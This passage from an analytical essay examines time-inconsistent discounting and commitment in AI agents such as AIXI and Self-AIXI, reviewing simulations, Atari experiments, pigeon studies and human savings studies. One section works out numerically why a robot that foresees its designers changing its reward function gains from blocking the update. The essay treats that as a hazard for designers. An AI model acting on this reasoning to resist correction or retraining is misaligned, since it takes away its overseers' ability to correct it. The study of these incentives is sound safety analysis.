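An agent doesn't always need a perfect self-model to have an incentive to commit itself. "It takes the 16 every Tuesday" is a simple rule, and a mixture that contains this rule can predict the lapses even if it can't predict everything else the agent does. But a self-model that misses a more complicated pattern could make the agent give up reward for a commitment it doesn't need, or refuse one it does.

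*A Model-Free Universal AI* introduces AIQI, an agent that goes further in leaving out planning. It predicts the values of its actions directly and takes the action with the highest predicted value. If it learned these values from what followed when it kept Tuesday's choice open, and measured the results by Monday's weights, it would find that keeping the choice open brings 8. It would then take the 9 without representing the fact that it changes its mind. To value a commitment, it would need to have tried one or something similar.

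### Agents inside their environment

Self-AIXI has one model of itself and another of the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* therefore calls it a "decoupled" agent, which has a self-model but doesn't consider itself part of the environment. An agent that uses a single model for both could learn that some events in the world change how it behaves. If it had seen a software update make it more patient, it could predict that another update would too, and take that into account when valuing the new one. It could learn the consequences of rewriting its own program as it learns those of any other action.

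A single model may also lead the agent to treat its present choice as evidence about its later ones. Catt and colleagues weight the policies in the self-model by the history before the current action, so Self-AIXI's choice today doesn't affect how it expects to act tomorrow. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* says that one definition of the value would make the agent "a kind of one-step causal decision theorist". Such an agent considers only what its action causes, while an evidential decision theorist also considers what the action reveals.

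The difference between causal and evidential agents matters for Ainslie's bargain between successive selves. By Tuesday's weights, waiting this week loses 1, while waiting next week would gain 1.33. A causal agent takes the 16, but an evidential agent waits if doing so raises its predicted chance of waiting next week by more than 75 percentage points. It would then keep the bargain without commitment, so binding would be worth less to it. But the required correlation is strong, and an agent that has given in every week has no data on what it does after waiting.

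### Considering or ignoring a change of reward function

Designers who expect to change an agent's reward function later face the same choice between foresight and naivety. Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that judge the future by their current reward function. Some of these agents take into account that their later selves may pursue a different reward function, while others ignore this.

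A shift in discount weights can be written as a change of this kind. If the agent at step $k$ multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $d^k_t$, its reward function for step $t$ in effect changes as $k$ advances. A sophisticated planner considers these changes, and a naive planner ignores them.

Suppose a robot's reward function rewards clean floors, and tomorrow its designers will change it to reward tidy shelves instead. By the current function, a day of cleaning floors is worth 10 and a day of tidying shelves is worth 2. The robot can block the update, which takes time worth 1. It can also give up 3 in value today to fetch floor polish, which adds 5 to tomorrow's value if the robot cleans the floors and nothing otherwise.

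| Robot | Blocks the update | Fetches polish | Result by the current function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers the change and can block it | Yes | Yes | 11 |
| Considers the change but can't block it | No | No | 2 |
| Ignores the change | No | Yes | −1 |

A robot that considers the change avoids wasting effort on plans that its successor will abandon, but it also has a reason to resist its designers. A robot that ignores the change expects to clean floors tomorrow whatever happens, so it won't sacrifice anything to prevent the update. Its designers can correct it, but they have to accept some useless polish. They also have to protect it from accidents, because it won't make an effort to avoid a fault that would corrupt its reward function.

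AIXI's naivety has the same advantage. A realistic agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would object to its designers raising the factor to 0.99, but AIXI would not give up anything to stop them. Designers who want to keep this advantage have reason to be careful about adding a self-model. Suppose the robot predicts its own behaviour from experience and assigns probability $p$ to still cleaning floors after an update. Allowing the update is then worth $2+8p$, and blocking it is worth 9. The robot blocks the update as soon as $p$ falls below $\tfrac78$, so it could begin to resist after seeing only a few earlier updates change what it did.

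## What experiments show about inconsistent agents

In simulations, agents with hyperbolic discount weights reverse their plans and can lose almost all the available reward as a result. Fewer experiments test whether an agent will restrict its own later choices when given the option. The subjects in those experiments are simple learning programs, pigeons and people, none of which can rewrite their own discount weights.

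### An agent that postpones for ever

Lamont and colleagues found no reversals in their agent with fixed-date weights, and ran the same test with hyperbolic weights. The agent, AIμ, is a version of AIXI that knows the true environment, so it can't err because of false beliefs. Over 200 steps, it faced the same choice between a reward of 4 immediately and 1,000 after six steps. Its weights were $1/(1+\kappa\times\text{delay})$, and the researchers varied $\kappa$ from 1.0 to 3.0 in steps of 0.2.

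At each step they recorded the agent's plan and checked whether its next action followed it. When $\kappa$ was below 1.8, the agent always pursued the 1,000 and earned 33,000 in total. When $\kappa$ was above 1.8, it always took the 4 and earned 792. It kept to its plans in both cases. At exactly 1.8, it planned at every step to take the 4 once more and then set out for the 1,000. It never set out, so it departed from its plan at all 200 steps and also earned 792. (The full version of the paper gives the two ranges of $\kappa$ the other way round, which would make the steeper discounters the more patient ones.)

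Lamont and colleagues detected no departures from plans when the same program used geometric discounting. With a discount factor of 0.5, however, it switched erratically between the two rewards, which they attribute to imprecise planning. Their test compares each action only with the plan from one step earlier, so it can miss departures from older plans.

Imprecise planning may also help to explain the reversals at $\kappa = 1.8$, because the hyperbolic formula alone doesn't predict them. If the agent sets out immediately, the 1,000 is five steps away and has a weight of $1/(1+1.8\times5) = 1/10$, so it is worth 100. If the agent takes the 4 first, the 1,000 is six steps away and worth about 85, for a total of about 89. An exact planner would therefore set out immediately, and the same is true at every other $\kappa$ in the experiment. The experiment shows that a planning program can postpone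 forever, but it isn't good evidence of how steep the discounting must be for this to happen.

Committing to set out would have raised AIμ's total reward from 792 to 33,000, but AIμ had no way to commit. Because it plans as AIXI does, it also would not have given up anything to be able to commit. The study therefore measures reversals and the reward lost to them, but not the incentive to prevent them.

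### Consistent and inconsistent agents in Atari games

Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, compared consistent and inconsistent agents in 50 Atari video games. Their agents approximate hyperbolic discounting with ten geometric discount factors $\gamma_i$. For each action, an agent learns one estimate of future reward per factor and adds the estimates together with weights $w_i$.

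The inconsistent agent follows a 2019 design by William Fedus and colleagues. It uses the same $w_i$ at every step, so its hyperbolic weights slide forward with it. At step $t$, the consistent agent replaces them with

$$w_{i,t}=\frac{w_i\gamma_i^t}{\sum_j w_j\gamma_j^t}.$$

This reduces the influence of the lower discount factors as the game goes on. With just two factors, 0.5 and 0.9, starting at equal weights, the 0.5 would have only 0.3 per cent of the total weight by step 10. The result is fixed-date discounting, with dates counted from the start of the episode, so the agent acts as though its first self had bound all its later selves to its own preferences.

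The researchers trained each agent three times on each game. The consistent agent did better than each of the others in most games:

| Compared with | Games in which the consistent agent scored higher | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent agent | 39 of 50 | 18.1% |
| Inconsistent agent that also knows the time step | 33 of 50 | 8.0% |
| Geometric agent with a factor of 0.99 | 40 of 50 | 51.3% |
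| Agent that acts only on the most patient of its ten estimates | 36 of 50 | 17.0% |

The comparison in the second row is the fairest test of consistency. The consistent agent has to know the time step, and that information could improve its play on its own. When the inconsistent agent also knew the time step, the consistent agent's median advantage fell by more than half. If the two agents were equally good, so that each game was like a coin toss, one or the other would win 33 or more games about 3 per cent of the time. The evidence for an advantage is therefore reasonable but not overwhelming. Moghimi and colleagues trained the agents for 40 million frames instead of the usual 200 million, and the gap might change with longer training.

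The scores add up rewards without discounting them, so they don't measure the value of binding, which depends on the first self's weights. They also favour patient agents. With the researchers' hyperbolic coefficient of 0.05, a reward loses half its weight over a delay of 20 steps. This delay stays the same for the inconsistent agent, but under the exact formula it grows to 1,020 steps for the consistent agent by step 1,000. Some of the consistent agent's advantage may therefore come from becoming more patient. The last row of the table suggests that patience isn't the whole explanation, but the agent in that comparison didn't know the time step.

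In a separate experiment, a simulated investor starts with 100 and can buy a goal halfway through for 100 or a goal twice as valuable at the end for 150. Over 30 periods, an investor with hyperbolic weights bought the first goal in 44 per cent of runs, compared with 28 per cent for one with a geometric factor of 0.99. Moghimi and colleagues interpret this as a preference reversal, but the hyperbolic investor's greater impatience is enough to explain it. The goals pay out at only two dates, so the investor's decisions depend only on the weight of the second date relative to the first. That ratio is 0.7 under the hyperbolic weights, and a geometric factor of about 0.976 would give the same ratio and the same best policy.

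None of these agents could change its own weights, and the researchers decided which ones would be consistent. The results therefore give designers a reason to prefer consistent discounting, but they don't show what an inconsistent agent would do if it could modify itself.

### Offering a simulated agent a commitment

In *A reinforcement learning model of precommitment in decision making*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2010) gave simulated agents a way to bind themselves. The agent first chose between two routes, each with a wait of 100 steps. One route led to a choice between a reward of 10 after one more step and a reward of 50 after fifty more steps. The other led only to the 50. Kurth-Nelson and Redish tested four learning models that earlier work had proposed as ways to produce hyperbolic discounting. Only one ever gave up the choice in order to avoid taking the 10.

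The model that did so chooses by averaging the estimates of 1,000 small learners, each with its own geometric discount factor. The average comes close to hyperbolic discounting with $\kappa=1$. When the model reached the choice, it preferred the reward of 10 to the reward of 50 by 5.2 to 1, but 100 steps earlier it had preferred the route without the 10 by 2.3 to 1.

The exact hyperbolic formula gives similar numbers, on the assumption that the agent picks each option with a probability proportional to its value:

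| Option | Value on reaching the choice | Value 100 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 | 5 | 0.098 |
| The 50 | 0.98 | 0.331 |
| Keeping the choice open | 4.3 | 0.136 |

An agent that keeps the choice open will take the 10 about 84 per cent of the time. By its earlier weights, the open route is therefore worth less than half as much as the route that leads only to the 50.

The other three models fail because they keep a single value for each situation. Suppose such a model has learned the values in the middle column, 4.3 for the open choice and 0.98 for the 50 alone. To decide which route to take 100 steps earlier, it discounts both values over the same wait, and this can't change which is larger. So a model that would take the 10 also prefers to keep the 10 available. The model with 1,000 learners avoids this problem because it keeps their estimates separate during the wait. After 100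 steps of discounting, most of the remaining value comes from the patient learners, whose estimates are higher for the 50.

An agent can therefore discount hyperbolically in simple tests and still have no incentive to bind itself. If its program discounts afresh at each stage, its evaluation of the early choice uses the same ranking of options that it will have at the later one. Whether an artificial agent has the incentive depends on how its program calculates value over several stages, not just on the discount curve it produces for a single delayed reward.

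The successful model also doesn't need to think about its successors. It learns the value of the open route from what happens after taking it, including the times it ends up with the 10. In effect, it becomes a sophisticated planner through experience. In a later review, *Don't Let Me Do That!*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012) suggest that people and animals might learn to commit themselves in this way, through habit alone. They also consider that a deliberate planning system might foresee what a more impulsive one will do, and they leave open how far commitment depends on insight.

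#### Timing and the shape of the curve

How far in advance the agent must choose depends on its discounting. Let $D$ be the wait before the choice. With exact hyperbolic weights, the 50 is worth more than the 10 at the outset if

$$\frac{50}{1+\kappa(D+50)}>\frac{10}{1+\kappa(D+1)},$$

which simplifies to $D>11.25-1/\kappa$. With $\kappa=1$, the agent prefers the commitment if the wait is longer than about ten steps. A less impatient agent with $\kappa=0.1$ needs only slightly more than one step, and no agent needs more than 11.25. If $\kappa$ is below $4/45$, the agent prefers the 50 even at the last moment and so has nothing to prevent.

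Kurth-Nelson and Redish found that steeper discounters were less inclined to commit themselves when the wait was 5 steps, but more inclined when it was 100 steps. At 100 steps, a steep hyperbolic discounter hardly distinguishes between the delays to the two rewards, so it mostly compares the rewards' sizes. An agent that is very impulsive when a reward is close may therefore be especially willing to bind itself well in advance.

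Small changes to the discount curve also had large effects. In one test with $\kappa=5$, reducing the number of learners from 1,000 to 100 removed the preference for commitment, although the average discount curve looked almost the same. Raising the most patient learner's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 restored the preference. Over long delays, that learner accounts for much of the remaining value.

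The 2012 review applies the model to two people whose choices were best fit by almost the same hyperbola. It supposes that they will choose between \$100 immediately and \$150 a day later, and that six days before the choice they can commit to the \$150. From their measured discount curves, the model predicts that both would take the \$100 if they hadn't committed, but that only one of them would choose to commit. Neither was actually offered the commitment. If the prediction is right, knowing that an agent's discounting is roughly hyperbolic isn't enough to predict whether it will bind itself.

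### Pigeons

*Commitment, choice and self-control* (Rachlin and Green, 1972) describes an earlier experiment that offered pigeons much the same choice. The pigeons could have 2 seconds of access to grain immediately or 4 seconds of access after a 4-second delay, and they always took the smaller reward. The experimenters then let them choose in advance between facing this decision and having only the larger reward available. When the decision was close, the pigeons chose to face it and then took the smaller reward, but when it was far enough away, they chose to have only the larger reward available.

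In George Ainslie's 1974 experiment, pigeons had to take an extra action to bind themselves to waiting. Pecking a key brought a small reward immediately, while waiting brought a larger one. Most of the pigeons pecked on more than 95 per cent of trials. Ainslie then added a second key that lit up earlier, and pecking it prevented the first key from becoming available. Three of the ten pigeons learned to use the second key consistently. They didn't peck it when it had no effect on the later choice, so they weren't just pecking any key that lit up.

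Both experiments show that commitment can occur without language, a theory of discounting or the ability to change one's own preferences. They don't show that the pigeons foresaw their later choices, because learning over many trials could produce the same behaviour. They also don't measure how much a pigeon would give up in order to commit. Ainslie's result suggests that the opportunity to commit may not be enough on its own, since seven of his ten pigeons did not learn to use the early key.

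In *Commitment using punishment* (1996), pigeons could choose a situation in which they would be punished if they later took the smaller reward. They chose this more often when the later decision was further away. The commitment was imperfect because they occasionally took the smaller reward anyway and were punished.

Penalties are less valuable to an agent whose successors sometimes make such mistakes. In the example with 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday, suppose Monday's agent sets a penalty of 2 for taking the 16. A reliable successor will wait, which is worth 10 to Monday's agent. If the successor mistakenly takes the 16 one time in ten, that outcome is worth only 7 to Monday's agent, and the average falls to 9.7. This is still better than the 8 the agent gets without any commitment, but worse than removing the 16 altogether.

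### People in the laboratory

*Restricting Temptations* compared several ways of resisting a smaller, earlier reward, in studies of 58 and 20 people. The rewards and delays were the same in each task. In both studies, people obtained the larger, later reward more often when they could commit in advance than when they had to rely on willpower or were simply asked to choose, though the difference between commitment and simple choice wasn't statistically significant in the smaller study.

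More impulsive people benefited more from being able to commit themselves. One would expect this if people commit themselves to counter weak willpower, but the result may partly reflect how the study measured impulsivity. People counted as impulsive if they often took the smaller reward in the willpower task, and those who rarely took it had little room to improve.

People may also commit themselves for reasons other than expecting their willpower to fail. *Conquering the inner couch potato* tested this with choices between a small immediate reward and a larger one that required waiting. The researchers fitted two models to the choices of 58 people, one that included willpower and a simpler one that did not. The simpler model had the better overall score, 2,044 against 2,256, on a measure that penalizes complexity and on which lower is better.

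That difference amounts to only about 3.7 points per person, which is in line with a penalty for the willpower model's extra complexity, and the two models explained the choices equally well. The data therefore don't support adding willpower to the model, but they do little to contradict it. The study also found no sign of a difference between two estimates of willpower that should have differed if willpower explained the results. If people precommit for another reason, such as to motivate themselves, then choosing to commit isn't by itself evidence that they foresee a reversal.

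### Commitment outside the laboratory

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin tested a savings commitment with a bank in the Philippines. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and offered a random group of 710 an account they couldn't withdraw from until they reached a date or savings target they had chosen. The account had no financial advantage over an ordinary one, yet 202 clients, or 28 per cent, opened it. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account than in the control group, even though most of those offered it had declined.

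Ashraf and colleagues also asked the clients hypothetical questions about receiving money at different times. Women who were more impatient about immediate rewards than about future ones were more likely to open the account, as theories of time-inconsistent discounting predict. This result supports a link between inconsistent preferences and commitment. But the account could also serve other purposes, such as protecting savings from relatives, so not everyone who opened one was necessarily binding a later self.

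In *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?* (2015), the economist David Laibson considers why such commitments aren't more common. A person who doesn't fully foresee their impatience will underestimate what a commitment is worth. In the earlier example, an agent that is 90 per cent sure on Monday that it will wait values binding itself at 0.2 instead of 2, and would refuse a commitment that required it to give up 0.3. Uncertainty about the future also makes flexibility valuable, and even a commitment that helps may not be worth what the agent must give up for it.

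These obstacles would affect an idealized agent differently. With full foresight, it would not underestimate the value of binding itself, and if rewriting itself required almost no sacrifice, even a small gain would justify doing so. Rewriting its successors' weights would also preserve its flexibility. Low demand for savings accounts and similar products is therefore weak evidence that such an agent would not modify itself. This evidence is more relevant to an agent that can only use outside commitments or has learned little about its own reversals.

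High demand for commitment contracts can also be misleading. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Mariana Carrera and colleagues offered such contracts to 1,248 gym members. The contracts gave people a financial incentive to meet a target for gym visits, but never more money than they could have had without a contract. Many people accepted, and the contracts led them to exercise more. But about half of those who took a contract to visit the gym more often also took one to visit it less often. Someone who understood their own self-control problem would have little reason to want both, so some of the demand probably came from confusion or from misjudging what the contracts were worth.

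Carrera and colleagues found little connection between whether people chose a contract and measures of how time-inconsistent they were, or believed themselves to be. When some participants were given information that made them more aware of their inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell. Foresight can still create a reason to bind oneself, but only with a commitment that is likely to work. These contracts imposed a loss on people who missed the target, so someone who realised they would probably miss it anyway had good reason to refuse. Likewise, a sophisticated Monday agent would refuse a penalty too small to make Tuesday's agent wait.

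Researchers also disagree about whether people's reversals come from inconsistent discount weights. Newall and Peacey (2026), in *It will be worth it, in the end*, propose that people choose short-term rewards because they have limited ability to deal with complex sets of choices. They contrast this explanation with hyperbolic discounting and its usual advice to precommit. Gabaix and Laibson's model of poor forecasting also produces apparent impatience without a conflict between selves. To the extent that people reverse their choices for such reasons, their reluctance to commit is weak evidence about an agent that evaluates every option correctly but whose discount weights do change.
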